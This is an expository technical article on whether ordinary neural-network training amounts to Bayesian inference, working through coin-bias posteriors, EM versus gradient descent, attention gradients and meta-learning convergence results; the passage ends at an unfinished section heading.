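# Does ordinary neural-network training produce probabilistic inference?

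## The claim and the terms needed to test it

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. In ordinary training, a programmer picks a loss (a score for how badly the network's outputs miss the right answers) and runs gradient descent, which repeatedly changes each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Bayesian inference assigns probabilities to things nobody has observed, such as hidden causes, and revises them by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in. Ordinary training doesn't specify any beliefs or hidden causes, but a number of researchers now argue that it produces Bayesian inference without anyone having designed it in.

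The case that ordinary training produces probabilistic inference begins from three behaviours of trained networks. *Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models* (Oursland, 2025) lists them as soft clustering, prototype specialisation and uncertainty tracking. Soft clustering means that a network divides an input among several groups, say 62 percent to one and 37 percent to another, instead of assigning it to only one. The network also converts each input into a list of numbers, which gives the input a position in the network's representation space. Prototype specialisation means that certain points or directions in that space, called prototypes, each come to correspond to one group of inputs, and the members of the group gather around their prototype. Uncertainty tracking means that the network spreads its probability widely over the possible answers when the input is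 uninformative, and narrows the spread as the input becomes more informative.

A Bayesian calculation would produce all of this, but so might other processes. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) ask whether transformers, the type of network behind current language models, perform Bayesian inference or approximate it through pattern matching. To answer that question, we first need to define its terms, and the example of a coin is enough to define most of them.

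### A coin with an unknown bias

Take a coin out of a bag of odd coins. Its bias θ, the probability that it lands heads, is a latent variable: an unobserved quantity that helps to generate the data. Suppose that before any toss every value of θ between 0 and 1 seems equally likely. This uniform distribution is the prior. After some tosses D, Bayes' rule gives the posterior, the distribution over θ once the evidence has come in:

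p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / p(D)

The likelihood, p(D | θ), is the probability of seeing those tosses if the bias were θ. Dividing by p(D) only scales the posterior so that it integrates to one. With a uniform prior, which is Beta(1,1), the posterior for a coin's bias is also a Beta distribution. *Discrete Binary Distributions* (Rasmussen, 2016) shows how to update it: each head adds one to the first parameter, and each tail adds one to the second.

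Someone about to bet wants a prediction more than an opinion about θ. The posterior predictive is the prediction for the next observation, averaged over the posterior:

p(heads next | D) = ∫ θ p(θ | D) dθ

With a uniform prior, the integral comes to (heads + 1) / (tosses + 2), the formula in Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession*.

One coin from the bag has landed heads on its only toss, and another has landed heads on seven of its ten tosses. The formula gives 2/3 for the first and 8/12, which is also 2/3, for the second.

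| | One head in one toss | Seven heads in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior | Beta(2,1) | Beta(8,4) |
| Prediction for heads | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Standard deviation of the posterior | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Probability that the coin favours heads | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Prediction after one more head | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Prediction after one more tail | 0.50 | 0.62 |

The two forecasts are identical, but they will differ after one more toss. Each involves two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the randomness of the toss itself and remains however many tosses are observed. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the bias, so more tosses reduce it. Averaging over the posterior combines both into one number. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) describes the epistemic part as "averaged out".

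*From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) gives an extreme version of the example. One forecaster is sure that the coin's bias towards heads is exactly 2/3. Another assigns probability 2/3 to the coin always landing heads and 1/3 to it always landing tails. Both give heads a probability of 2/3 on the first toss. But the first forecaster gives ten tails in a row a probability of 1 in 59,049, while the second gives it 1 in 3. After seeing one head, the first forecaster stays at 2/3, while the second becomes certain that every later toss will land heads.

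So a single prediction does not reveal the uncertainty behind it, whether it comes from a gambler or a network. When an image classifier splits its probability evenly between two labels, the picture may be ambiguous or the classifier may have been trained on too few similar ones. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) points out that an observer cannot tell which from the split alone. An observer can distinguish these cases by supplying more evidence and measuring how far the prediction moves, or by asking for the joint probability of several outcomes. For the two coins above, the probability of heads on both of the next two tosses is 0.50 for the first and 0.46 for the second.

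### Entropy, divergence and loss

Comparing a network with the correct Bayesian answer requires some measure of agreement. Predictive entropy is the uncertainty of a prediction, in bits:

H = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes y. Certainty has an entropy of zero, an even chance has 1 bit, and a forecast of 2/3 has 0.918 bits. A forecast of 1/3 for heads also has 0.918 bits, although it favours the opposite side. Two predictions can therefore match in entropy and still disagree, a caveat that Agarwal and colleagues attach to their own use of the measure. KL divergence compares the whole distributions:

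KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log₂ (p(y) / q(y))

It is zero when p and q are the same and positive otherwise.

Cross-entropy, the standard training loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct answer. Suppose the posterior predictive probability of heads is 2/3 and a network predicts 1/2. Its loss is 1 bit per toss. The lowest possible expected loss on this coin is 0.918 bits, and the remaining 0.082 bits is the KL divergence between the two forecasts. Expected cross-entropy is always the sum of these two parts, the lowest possible expected loss and a KL divergence. Wen and colleagues use this to show that ranking predictors by cross-entropy gives the same order as ranking them by expected KL divergence from the correct posterior predictive.

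This suggests why training might lead to Bayesian inference, but it does not make the claim true by definition. Lecture notes from the University of Cambridge describe standard cross-entropy training as maximum likelihood, the search for the single parameter setting that makes the data most probable. For the coin that has landed heads once, maximum likelihood gives a bias of 1, meaning the coin never lands tails. The procedure uses no prior and computes no posterior, so if a network trained this way gives 2/3 instead, that result needs an explanation.

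### Mixtures and soft assignment

The vocabulary for clustering comes from mixture models, in which each data point comes from one of several components and nobody observes which. The component label is the latent variable here. Its posterior probability, given the point, is the component's responsibility:

responsibility of k = (share of k × likelihood under k) / (the same product, summed over all components)

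Boston University's *GMM Appendix D* gives an example with three round clouds of points, centred at (0,0), (3,3) and (0,5), which contain 30, 50 and 20 percent of the data. A point at (1.5, 1.5) is equally far from the first two centres, so those clouds' responsibilities for it, 0.37 and 0.62, differ only because of their prior shares. The third cloud's responsibility is almost zero. For a point at (2, 2), which is closer to the second centre, the second cloud's responsibility is 0.97.

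The responsibility formula is a softmax, a function that exponentiates each score in a list and divides the results by their sum. Here, each score is the logarithm of a component's share plus the logarithm of its likelihood. Classifiers use softmax to produce their output probabilities, and transformers also use it in their attention layers to set how much each position in the input contributes to the processing of another. But softmax turns any list of scores into positive numbers that add to one. Whether those numbers are posterior probabilities depends on where the scores came from, so soft assignment alone is weak evidence of inference.

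In practice nobody knows the centres of the clouds either. Expectation-maximisation (EM) is the classical algorithm for finding them. It starts from a guess, computes every point's responsibilities under that guess, moves each centre to the average of all the points, weighted by responsibility, and repeats. The point at (1.5, 1.5) would count towards the second centre's average with weight 0.62 and towards the first's with weight 0.37. Each cloud ends up with its own prototype, and the algorithm has produced two of the three behaviours that prompted this discussion. It has not produced a distribution over where the centres might be. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) stress in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention* that EM returns a point estimate, whereas a fully Bayesian treatment would average over the parameters.

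### Three claims under one name

Researchers who call neural networks Bayesian may be making any of three claims, which differ in what is uncertain and in when the inference is supposed to happen.

The EM claim is that, during training, gradient descent updates a network in steps that resemble those of EM, with some quantity in the network acting as the responsibilities. Oursland defends a strong version, based on the identity that, for a certain family of losses, the gradient with respect to a component's distance from the input equals that component's responsibility, up to sign. Agarwal and colleagues defend a more cautious version for attention layers. They call the analogy "structural rather than variational", meaning that the updates have the form of EM although there is no mixture likelihood for them to maximise. In both versions, the uncertainty is about which component is responsible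 for a given input.

The in-context claim is about a trained network whose weights are fixed. Given a run of tosses from a new coin, the network predicts heads with probability 2/3 after one head and 3/4 after two, matching the posterior predictive. The uncertainty is about a feature of the input, this coin's bias, and the inference takes place within a single pass over that input. Agarwal and colleagues make this claim in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* and state explicitly that they do not claim a posterior over the network's weights.

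The weight-posterior claim treats the network's weights as the latent variable and the training data as the evidence, so that a prior over weights gives rise to a weight posterior. Training then counts as Bayesian if it produces any given network about as often as a random draw from that posterior would. The claim is usually about stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each step from a small random batch of examples. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) is an early statement of the claim, for SGD with a constant step size. In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) argue for a tempered posterior, which gives the data more or less influence than Bayes' rule would, with an adjustment for which weights SGD can reach.

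*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) states the comparison most concretely. It compares functions, meaning the full set of answers a network gives, because many settings of the weights compute the same function. The first quantity is how often SGD, run many times from random starting weights, arrives at a particular function that fits the training data without error. The second is that function's Bayesian posterior probability. If weights are drawn at random, with no training, and only the draws that fit the data are kept, this probability is the share of the kept draws that compute the function. The claim is that the two quantities roughly agree.

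These approaches give different answers after a coin lands heads once, starting from a uniform prior on its bias. A point estimate of the kind EM produces puts the bias at 1. An in-context Bayesian predicts heads on the next flip with probability 2/3. A posterior sampler draws a bias from Beta(2,1), perhaps 0.9 or 0.4, and uses it as the probability of heads. Its predictions approach 2/3 only when averaged over many draws.

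Evidence for one claim is therefore not evidence for another. An engineer could write by hand the weights of a network that counts heads and applies Laplace's formula. The in-context claim would be true of that network even though gradient descent played no part in making it. An image classifier could receive EM-like updates throughout training and still process each image separately, with no sequence of evidence to accumulate. A single trained network is also only one outcome of training, so its predictions, however good, cannot show how often training would reach those weights. Oursland says his own result does not explain in-context inference. The claims may still be connected, since training has to produce the in-context behaviour somehow, but that connection needs a separate argument.

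### What counts as mere pattern fitting

The rival explanation for any Bayesian-looking output is that the network has only fitted patterns. Here, fitting patterns means learning a rule that gives the right outputs on familiar inputs without combining prior and evidence in a way that carries over to new inputs.

A lookup table is the clearest case of a pattern fitter. There are 2,046 possible sequences of one to ten tosses. A table that lists the correct posterior predictive for each one will match a Bayesian's predictions on all of them, with a KL divergence of zero, but it has no entry for a sequence of eleven. Somebody who counts heads and applies the formula can continue to any number of tosses. Good calibration, which means that stated probabilities match actual frequencies, would not reveal a pattern fitter either. A forecaster who gives heads a probability of 1/2 before every toss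 of every coin in the bag is perfectly calibrated without having learned anything from the tosses.

Laplace's formula is a more awkward case because it uses only two counts and a division, with no integral and no representation of θ. It still meets the working definition as long as the coins keep coming from the same bag. Rasmussen also works through a bag in which most coins are nearly fair, with a prior of Beta(3,3), and there the right prediction after one head is 4/7. A network that has learned only Laplace's formula will still predict 2/3, even if its input describes the new bag. Carrying over is therefore a matter of degree. A rule can extend to longer sequences but fail on a new prior, and a network that handles new priors may fail on a new kind of evidence. Researchers also disagree about whether correct outputs would be enough, however wide the range of inputs, or whether the network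 must also represent something like a posterior internally. On either view, a test has to specify which inputs were familiar from training and how the new ones differ.

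## Derivation: training gradients as soft assignments

A reader can check most of the EM claim with pencil and paper by comparing one step of EM with a gradient step on the same data.

### One round of EM

Suppose three points on a line, at 1, 2 and 6, come from two bell curves (Gaussians) with equal mixing weights and a variance of one. The initial guess is that the curves are centred at 0 and 4.

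The E-step, short for expectation, computes responsibilities under that guess. The point at 1 belongs almost wholly to the first curve, which gets a responsibility of 0.982 for it. The point at 2 lies halfway between the centres, so each curve gets 0.5. The point at 6 belongs to the second curve. The M-step, short for maximisation, then moves each centre to its weighted average:

new centre of j = Σᵢ rᵢⱼ xᵢ / Σᵢ rᵢⱼ

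where rᵢⱼ is the responsibility of component j for point i. The first centre moves from 0 to 1.34 and the second from 4 to 4.62. If the shares and widths of the curves are also unknown, the M-step re-estimates them with the same weights.

### The log-sum-exp identity

Oursland considers a network that outputs one number dⱼ for each of several components, and reads that number as the distance between the input and the component's prototype. The quantity exp(−dⱼ) then plays the part of a likelihood, since it shrinks as the distance grows. The objective is the logarithm of the sum of these quantities:

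L = log Σⱼ exp(−dⱼ)

If exp(−dⱼ) is proportional to the probability of the input under component j, and the components have equal shares, then L is the log-probability of the input under the mixture, up to a constant, so fitting the mixture means raising L.

To find how L responds to a single distance, write Z for the sum inside the logarithm. The derivative of log Z is the derivative of Z divided by Z. Only one term of Z contains dⱼ, and the derivative of that term is −exp(−dⱼ). Therefore

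∂L/∂dⱼ = −exp(−dⱼ) / Z = −rⱼ

The fraction is the softmax of the negative distances, which is also the formula for the responsibility of component j. Distances of 1, 2 and 4 give the following values.

| | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| exp(−distance) | 0.368 | 0.135 | 0.018 |
| Responsibility | 0.705 | 0.259 | 0.035 |
| Gradient of L | −0.705 | −0.259 | −0.035 |
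| Gradient of cross-entropy if class 2 is correct | −0.705 | +0.741 | −0.035 |

This agrees with a direct check, in which increasing the first distance from 1 to 1.01 lowers L by 0.0070, or 0.705 times the change. Training software usually minimises a loss, so it would use −L, whose gradients are the responsibilities with a plus sign. Each descent step then shortens all three distances, the first one most.

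Training changes weights and not distances directly, so the gradient has to pass through one more derivative. For the two bell curves, the distance is half the squared gap between the point and the centre, and a gradient step moves centre j by

learning rate × Σᵢ rᵢⱼ (xᵢ − centre of j)

With a learning rate of 0.1, the gradient step moves the first centre from 0 to 0.20 and the second from 4 to 4.09. EM moved them to 1.34 and 4.62. Both algorithms use the same responsibilities and move each centre in the same direction, but the gradient step is much shorter.

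The algebra holds for any list of numbers, but Oursland grants that the EM reading depends on treating them as distances. He argues for this using the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how many standard deviations a point lies from the centre of a Gaussian cloud. Along one axis of the cloud, this distance has the form |Wx + b|, which a linear layer followed by an absolute value can compute. The common activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, can supply the absolute value because ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z) = |z|. This shows that a layer can compute such a distance, but not that a trained layer does, since the expression has the same form even when W and b correspond to no cluster in the data.

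### Adding a label

A classifier outputs one score (a logit) per class, and Oursland treats each logit as a negative distance. The cross-entropy loss for an example whose correct class is y becomes

loss = d_y + log Σₖ exp(−dₖ)

The second term is L again. The first adds 1 to the gradient for the correct class, so that gradient is 1 − r_y, while every other class keeps −rⱼ. In the example, if the second class is correct, a descent step with a learning rate of 0.1 moves the distances from 1, 2 and 4 to 1.07, 1.93 and 4.00. The step reduces the correct class's distance in proportion to 1 − r_y and increases each wrong class's distance in proportion to its responsibility, so the first distance grows about twenty times as much as the third.

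This is the familiar classification gradient, predicted probability minus target, with the sign reversed. Calling it EM is harder to justify here than it was for the unlabelled points, because EM handles unobserved assignments and here the label supplies the assignment. Soft competition remains only in how the update is distributed among the wrong classes.

The softmax also discards information that a mixture model would use. Adding 100 to every distance leaves all the responsibilities unchanged, because the extra factor cancels between the numerator and denominator. A classifier therefore must divide all its probability among the known classes, even when an input is far from all of them.

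### Attention: competition over usefulness

In an attention layer, each position i has a query vector, which the layer compares with the key vector at every position j to get a score sᵢⱼ. A softmax over the scores gives attention weights αᵢⱼ, and the output at position i is the average of the value vectors vⱼ under those weights. The attention weights resemble the responsibilities in a mixture model, and the values resemble its prototypes. In December 2025, Oursland concluded that attention is mixture modelling. The identity above does not establish this, because it requires the log-sum-exp to be the loss, and a transformer's attention softmax is inside the network, before the cross-entropy loss.

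The correct gradients follow from the chain rule. Let uᵢ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the attention output at position i, so that moving the output along uᵢ makes the prediction worse. A value vector vⱼ enters that output with weight αᵢⱼ, so its gradient is

∂loss/∂vⱼ = Σᵢ αᵢⱼ uᵢ

For the scores, first consider raising the weight αᵢⱼ by a small amount. This adds a little more of vⱼ to the output and changes the loss at the rate bᵢⱼ = uᵢ · vⱼ. A positive b means that the value at j is harmful to position i's prediction, and a negative b means that it is helpful. But raising the score sᵢⱼ also takes weight away from all the other positions. When both effects are included, the gradient is

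∂loss/∂sᵢⱼ = αᵢⱼ (bᵢⱼ − b̄ᵢ)

where b̄ᵢ is the average of b at position i, weighted by attention. Agarwal and colleagues derive both formulas for attention under cross-entropy. The July 2026 revision of Oursland's paper adopts them and points out that they hold for any softmax inside a network.

Suppose the three attention weights are again 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035, and the values behind them have b equal to +1, −1 and −3. The weighted average of b is 0.34, and the score gradients are +0.465, −0.348 and −0.117. Gradient descent lowers the first score, even though its key matches the query best by far, and raises the other two. In the mixture, the same responsibilities would have drawn the first component closest to the input. This is because the mixture objective improves whenever some component is near the input, whereas a transformer's loss depends on the attention weights only through the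 output they produce, so a good match between query and key reduces the loss only if the value behind the key helps with the prediction.

Responsibility still limits how fast each score changes. The third value is the most helpful, but its score rises only a third as much as the second's because its attention weight is small.

The value formula is closer to the M-step, since each value moves against the errors of the positions that attend to it, weighted by how much they attend. In a Gaussian mixture, though, the weighted quantities are data points, and here they are error signals from the rest of the network. Agarwal and colleagues therefore call the analogy only structural, and they don't claim that each update is guaranteed to improve an EM-style objective. Another difference is that the network computes the value vectors afresh for each input. Training adjusts the matrix that produces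 them, and that matrix's gradient sums the same weighted errors over all inputs.

Together, the two formulas explain specialisation. When a value helps a query, the query attends to it more. That query's errors then count for more in the value's next update, which makes the value more helpful to it. The formulas may also explain why attention patterns often settle before the values do. Score gradients vanish once all attended values are equally useful, but value gradients continue as long as there are error signals. Agarwal and colleagues tested an EM-inspired training schedule, with a larger learning rate for the values, on a synthetic sequence task. It reached low loss and focused attention patterns much sooner than ordinary SGD, though both ended at similar solutions.

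### How much of EM gradient descent inherits

Statisticians already had the identity in a more general form, called Fisher's identity. For any model with a latent variable, the gradient of the log-likelihood equals the posterior average of the gradient one would compute if the latent variable were known. For a mixture with parameters θ, the proof takes one line:

∂ log p(x)/∂θ = Σⱼ [∂p(x, j)/∂θ] / p(x) = Σⱼ p(j | x) ∂ log p(x, j)/∂θ

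The weight p(j | x) is the responsibility rⱼ. Setting log p(x, j) to −dⱼ and differentiating log p(x) with respect to dⱼ gives −rⱼ. Oursland listed the theorem as a contribution in the first version of his paper. In the revision, he credits Fisher's identity and makes the narrower claim that standard training losses already have this form, though no one intended it.

Xu and Jordan (1996), in *On Convergence Properties of the EM Algorithm for Gaussian Mixtures*, showed that a whole EM step equals the gradient multiplied by a matrix, and gave an explicit formula for the matrix. In the three-point example, the matrix reduces to a single number per centre, 1 divided by the centre's total responsibility. This number is 0.67 for the first centre and 0.66 for the second, where gradient descent used 0.1 for both. Because the matrix is positive definite, it can change the step's length and direction,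 but the step still points uphill.

In special cases the two algorithms coincide. For two equally common Gaussians centred at θ and −θ, EM is exactly gradient ascent with a step size of one, according to *Randomly initialized EM algorithm for two-component Gaussian mixture achieves near optimality* (2019). *Likelihood Maximization and Moment Matching in Low SNR Gaussian Mixture Models* (2020) finds that EM also reduces to gradient descent on the centres, with a needlessly small step, when the shares are known and the noise is heavy.

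Elsewhere the rescaling can help a lot. In the memo that preceded their article, Jordan and Xu (1995) drew 1,000 points from two Gaussians with means of −2 and 2 and measured the condition number near the solution, which describes how elongated the likelihood surface is. At a condition number of 1, the surface is round and a gradient step points straight at the peak, while at high values the steps zigzag. The condition number was 33.5 for gradient ascent, with the shares constrained to add to one, and 3.6 for EM. EM also raises the likelihood at every iteration without a learning rate, whereas gradient ascent is guaranteed to do so only if the steps are small enough.

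One could object that an algorithm without separate E- and M-steps should not count as EM at all. Neal and Hinton, in *A View of the EM Algorithm*, give grounds for a more generous definition. They treat both steps as maximising one function,

F(q, θ) = log p(x | θ) − KL(q ‖ posterior)

where q is any distribution over the latent variable. The E-step sets q to the posterior, which brings the KL divergence to zero. The M-step holds q fixed and changes θ to raise F. On this view, partial improvements are legitimate too. A small gradient step on θ, taken while q equals the posterior, raises F, and the log-likelihood must then rise as well because it is never below F. Gradient descent on a mixture loss is a generalised EM in this sense, provided the steps are small.

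Gradient descent can still end up at a different solution from EM. Zhang, Poupart and Trimponias (2019), in *Comparing EM with GD in Mixture Models of Two Components*, studied what happens when one component starts with almost no share of the data. EM multiplies that share by some factor at each step, so it grows exponentially, while gradient descent adds a roughly constant amount. Starting from a share of 0.0001, gradient descent with a step size of 0.01 reached only 0.0015 after 100 steps.

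With yes-or-no data instead of Gaussian data, gradient descent and EM differed in more than speed. Zhang and colleagues proved that gradient descent can get stuck in solutions that leave a component unused, whereas EM escapes them. They then ran both algorithms from 60 random starts for each combination of two to six components and two to six variables. EM used every component in every run, while gradient descent left at least one unused in 10 to 68 percent of runs, depending on the combination.

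These mixtures were fitted directly, without a neural network. *Learning Mixtures of Experts with EM* (2024) studies a model closer to deep learning, in which a gating function divides inputs among several sub-models. EM again needed far fewer iterations than gradient descent, both on synthetic data and on Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing images. So even when the loss is a log-sum-exp, where the mixture interpretation is most natural, gradient descent can share a gradient with EM but take different steps and reach a different solution.

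### What the July 2026 revision gave up

In the first version of his paper, Oursland wrote that gradient descent on these objectives is exactly EM, and added, "Every trained network has been doing EM all along." He also called the Bayesian structure that Agarwal and colleagues had observed in trained transformers a necessary consequence of the loss. He included a disclaimer about convergence, but it did little to limit these claims.

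The revision replaces the sentence about every trained network with a claim about "responsibility-weighted learning". It now derives the structure of the gradients from the loss, rather than the Bayesian structure of the finished network. It also distinguishes the case where the log-sum-exp is the loss from attention, where the likelihood interpretation fails. It limits the identity to parameter updates during training, so the identity does not cover in-context inference.

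Some connection to in-context inference remains. Oursland notes that training under cross-entropy drives a network towards the posterior predictive, so a network that trains successfully should make Bayesian predictions. But this argument concerns the end point of training, so it would hold for any optimiser that reached that point, whether or not its steps resembled EM.

### Removing normalisation

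The identity depends on dividing by Z, which some common networks don't do. One example is a network that tags photographs, where one picture may show a beach, a dog and a sunset. Each tag has its own sigmoid, a function that turns one score into a probability between 0 and 1, and the loss is a sum of separate yes-or-no cross-entropies. With scores of −1, −2 and −4, the probabilities are 0.27, 0.12 and 0.02. They need not add to one, and changing the second score doesn't affect the gradients for the other two. Oursland accepts that nothing in such a network acts as a responsibility.

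The tagging network can still learn accurate probabilities, because each cross-entropy is lowest on average when its predicted probability is correct. A network can therefore report uncertainty well without implicit EM, so implicit EM can't explain every case of uncertainty tracking.

Oursland gives another example, a loss that sums exp(−dⱼ²/σ²) over the prototypes without taking the logarithm. An input far from every prototype then has almost no effect on training. The log-sum-exp loss always assigns such an input to the components, and distances of 101, 102 and 104 from three components give the same weights as distances of 1, 2 and 4.

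### Removing the volume term

A true Gaussian density has a part that the bare distance leaves out. In one dimension, let w be one divided by the standard deviation. The log-density of a point x is then, up to a constant,

log w − ½ w² (x − μ)²

The first part is the volume term, which keeps the total probability equal to one as the curve widens or narrows. The second is the distance term. Without log w, training can maximise the objective by shrinking w to zero. Every input is then at distance zero from every prototype, and the network has learned nothing. With log w included, the objective at w = 0 is minus infinity, and the best w matches the spread of the data.

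In the revision, Oursland extends this to many dimensions, where log w becomes the logarithm of the determinant of a component's weight matrix. Including it turns the log-sum-exp into the exact likelihood of a Gaussian mixture, and the identity still holds. Elsewhere in the paper, he says that a component without this volume term can shrink its covariance to a point and reach infinite density. That is a mistake, because exp(−d) can't exceed one for any distance, and leaving the term out instead makes components infinitely wide. Shrinking to a point is a well-known problem with the full likelihood, which includes the volume term, and it also affects classical EM.

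Labels remove much of the risk of collapse. A classifier that puts every input at the same distance from every class gives each class an equal probability, so its loss is higher than that of a network that tells the classes apart. Collapse is therefore mainly a danger in unsupervised training.

### An autoencoder built from the theory

Oursland (2026), in *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles*, built an unsupervised network to test these predictions. A sparse autoencoder normally has an encoder, which turns an input into a list of features of which few should be active, and a decoder, which reconstructs the input from them. Oursland kept only the encoder, a single linear layer with ReLU and 64 outputs, and trained it on MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. He read the outputs as distances, so that zero means a perfect match. The loss had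 three parts:

loss = −log Σⱼ exp(−dⱼ) − Σⱼ log Var(dⱼ) + ‖Corr(d) − I‖²

The variance term penalises any output that barely changes from image to image, and it stands in for the volume term. The decorrelation term penalises outputs that rise and fall together by summing the squared correlations between different outputs.

Before training, Oursland checked the identity on 8,192 random values. The computed gradient differed from the responsibility by at most 4.47 × 10⁻⁸, which is rounding error. This confirms that the code is correct, but the identity already follows from calculus. The ablation, which removed terms from the loss in turn, was a more serious test. He trained each configuration three times for 100 passes through the data and counted a unit as dead if its variance fell below 0.01.

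| Terms in the loss | Dead units | Redundancy (summed squared correlations) | Entropy of responsibilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-sum-exp only | 64 of 64 | – | 4.16 |
| Log-sum-exp and variance | 0 | 1875 | 3.77 |
| All three | 0 | 29 | 3.85 |
| Variance and decorrelation only | 0 | 28 | 1.99 |

The bare objective collapsed, as predicted. Its entropy of 4.16 is the natural logarithm of 64, so the model divided every image evenly among all 64 components. Adding the variance term kept every unit alive but left the units highly redundant. Oursland calls them nearly identical, though a total of 1875 over 4,032 pairings implies a typical correlation of about 0.68. Decorrelation reduced that to about 0.08.

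The last row is awkward for the theory. Without the log-sum-exp, the network had no dead units and just as little redundancy, so the two penalties were enough to prevent both problems. The log-sum-exp raised the entropy, making the assignments softer. An entropy of 3.85 corresponds to an even split among 47 components. In a separate comparison with the same training settings, an average of 17.2 of the 64 outputs were above zero for any image, which leaves about 47 at a distance of exactly zero. The two figures are consistent if a typical image matches about 47 components perfectly and divides its responsibility almost evenly among them. In that case, the components are not behaving much like prototypes that compete for their own kinds of digit.

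When Oursland displayed each unit's weights as an image, many looked like prototypes of whole digits, including several variants of the same digit. The encoder weights of a standard sparse autoencoder looked mostly like noise. A simple linear classifier trained on the new network's features identified 93.4 percent of test digits, compared with 90.3 percent for the standard autoencoder's features and roughly 92 percent for raw pixels. The new network had half as many parameters as the standard autoencoder but reconstructed images much less accurately, with an error of 0.143 compared with 0.026. Oursland tuned neither model and warns against reading much into the comparison.

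Oursland also trained the network with plain SGD and with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, at learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.1. Accuracy stayed between 92.2 and 93.6 percent, even though Adam reached far lower losses than SGD, −1420 against −967 at the highest rate. He speculates that responsibility weighting makes the problem easy to optimise, and leaves open what Adam was improving. The overall scale of the outputs is a likely candidate. Multiplying every weight and bias by the same number leaves the correlations unchanged, and the variance term falls without limit as that number grows. The log-sum-exp term changes little as long as each image has some component at distance zero. A 34-fold increase in scale would account for the whole difference in loss without changing the shape of any feature.

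## Theory: what predictions and weights training converges to

The gradient formulas describe single steps of training. Other theoretical results describe where those steps lead. Some give the predictions that minimise the loss, and others estimate how often training arrives at a given setting of the weights.

### The best possible predictions

A network trained by maximum likelihood can still predict a 2/3 chance of heads after one head, because it trains on many coins. Suppose a programmer draws 900 coins from a bag in which every bias is equally common, tosses each coin twice, and trains a network to predict the second toss from the first. About 450 coins land heads first. Coins that favour heads are over-represented among these, so about 300 land heads again. The training data don't include any coin's bias, but maximum likelihood on these 450 sequences gives 300/450, which is the Bayesian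 answer of 2/3.

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, set out the general result. Each training sequence starts with a random draw of a latent variable θ from a prior, and the observations then follow from θ. The network reads a context c, meaning the observations so far, and outputs a distribution q(y | c) over the next one. Among all the sequences that begin with c, the values of θ follow the posterior p(θ | c). The next observation therefore follows the posterior predictive:

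p(y | c) = ∫ p(y | θ, c) p(θ | c) dθ

In that context, the network's expected cross-entropy is −Σ p(y | c) log q(y | c). Adding and subtracting Σ p(y | c) log p(y | c) splits this into an entropy and a KL divergence. Averaging over contexts then gives

expected loss = average of H(p(· | c)) + average of KL(p(· | c) ‖ q(· | c))

The first term does not depend on the network. The second cannot be negative, because log t is never greater than t − 1, and so

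−KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(q/p) ≤ Σ p (q/p − 1) = Σ q − Σ p = 0

with equality only when q and p are the same. The expected loss is therefore lowest when the network outputs the posterior predictive in every context that occurs, and any excess loss equals the average KL divergence from it.

Ortega and colleagues describe the result as amortised inference. Training does the work of the Bayesian calculation in advance, and the finished network maps evidence to predictions with its weights fixed. A network that reads one toss at a time must store in memory whatever its prediction depends on, which for coins means the numbers of heads and tails. They trained a small recurrent network on sequences of ten tosses and plotted its memory states in two dimensions, where the states formed a grid much like the grid of possible counts. However, the loss does not reward this arrangement, and they warn that different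 random starts can produce different ones.

Many posteriors give the same prediction of 2/3 for the next flip but differ in their predictions for longer sequences. After one head, a Bayesian with a uniform prior gives one, two and three further heads in a row probabilities of 2/3, 1/2 and 2/5. Somebody certain that the bias θ is 2/3 gives 2/3, 4/9 and 8/27. These probabilities are the averages of θ, θ² and θ³ under the posterior, and because θ lies between 0 and 1, the averages of all its powers determine the posterior. The optimum fixes the predictions in every context, so an ideal predictor for sequences of any length implies a complete posterior, even if nothing inside the network represents one. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) uses a more general form of this fact to recover priors and posteriors from the sequences that trained transformers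 generate.

### What the theorem assumes

Aswadi and colleagues list three requirements for a transformer to match the posterior predictive exactly: enough capacity, infinite data and perfect optimisation. Real training never meets all three, so a trained network can at best approximate the posterior predictive. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020) makes similar assumptions, that the network can represent the optimal strategy and that training converges to it. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) repeats these assumptions.

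Each requirement can fail separately. A network with too little capacity to remember the first toss can do no better than predict 1/2 every time. With limited data, minimising the loss fits the network to the sample rather than to the bag. If 310 of the 450 coins happen to land heads again, the best prediction on that sample is 0.69, and a large enough network may lower its training loss further by memorising individual sequences. Optimisation may also fail, because the proof identifies the minimum of the loss but gives no reason to think that gradient descent gets near it. Agarwal and colleagues include a short version of the proof in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* and note that the theorem defines the best function but does not establish that a given type of network can represent or learn it.

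The training distribution also fixes the prior. Suppose 90% of the training coins are fair and the rest have two heads. After one head, the probability that the coin has two heads is 0.18, so the ideal network predicts heads with probability 0.59. If the network is instead given a coin with two tails, the first tail rules out the two-headed coin, and the network predicts 1/2 from then on, however many tails follow. This inference is correct under the training prior, which gives two-tailed coins zero probability. Trained networks do not always adopt the prior implied by their data, particularly when they train on a limited variety of tasks, but the theorem guarantees nothing better than that prior.

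The theorem guarantees nothing about contexts that never occur in training. Ortega and colleagues expect a match only for the most probable sequences, and note that performance on sequences longer than those in training depends on how well the network generalises.

### A small average can hide a large error

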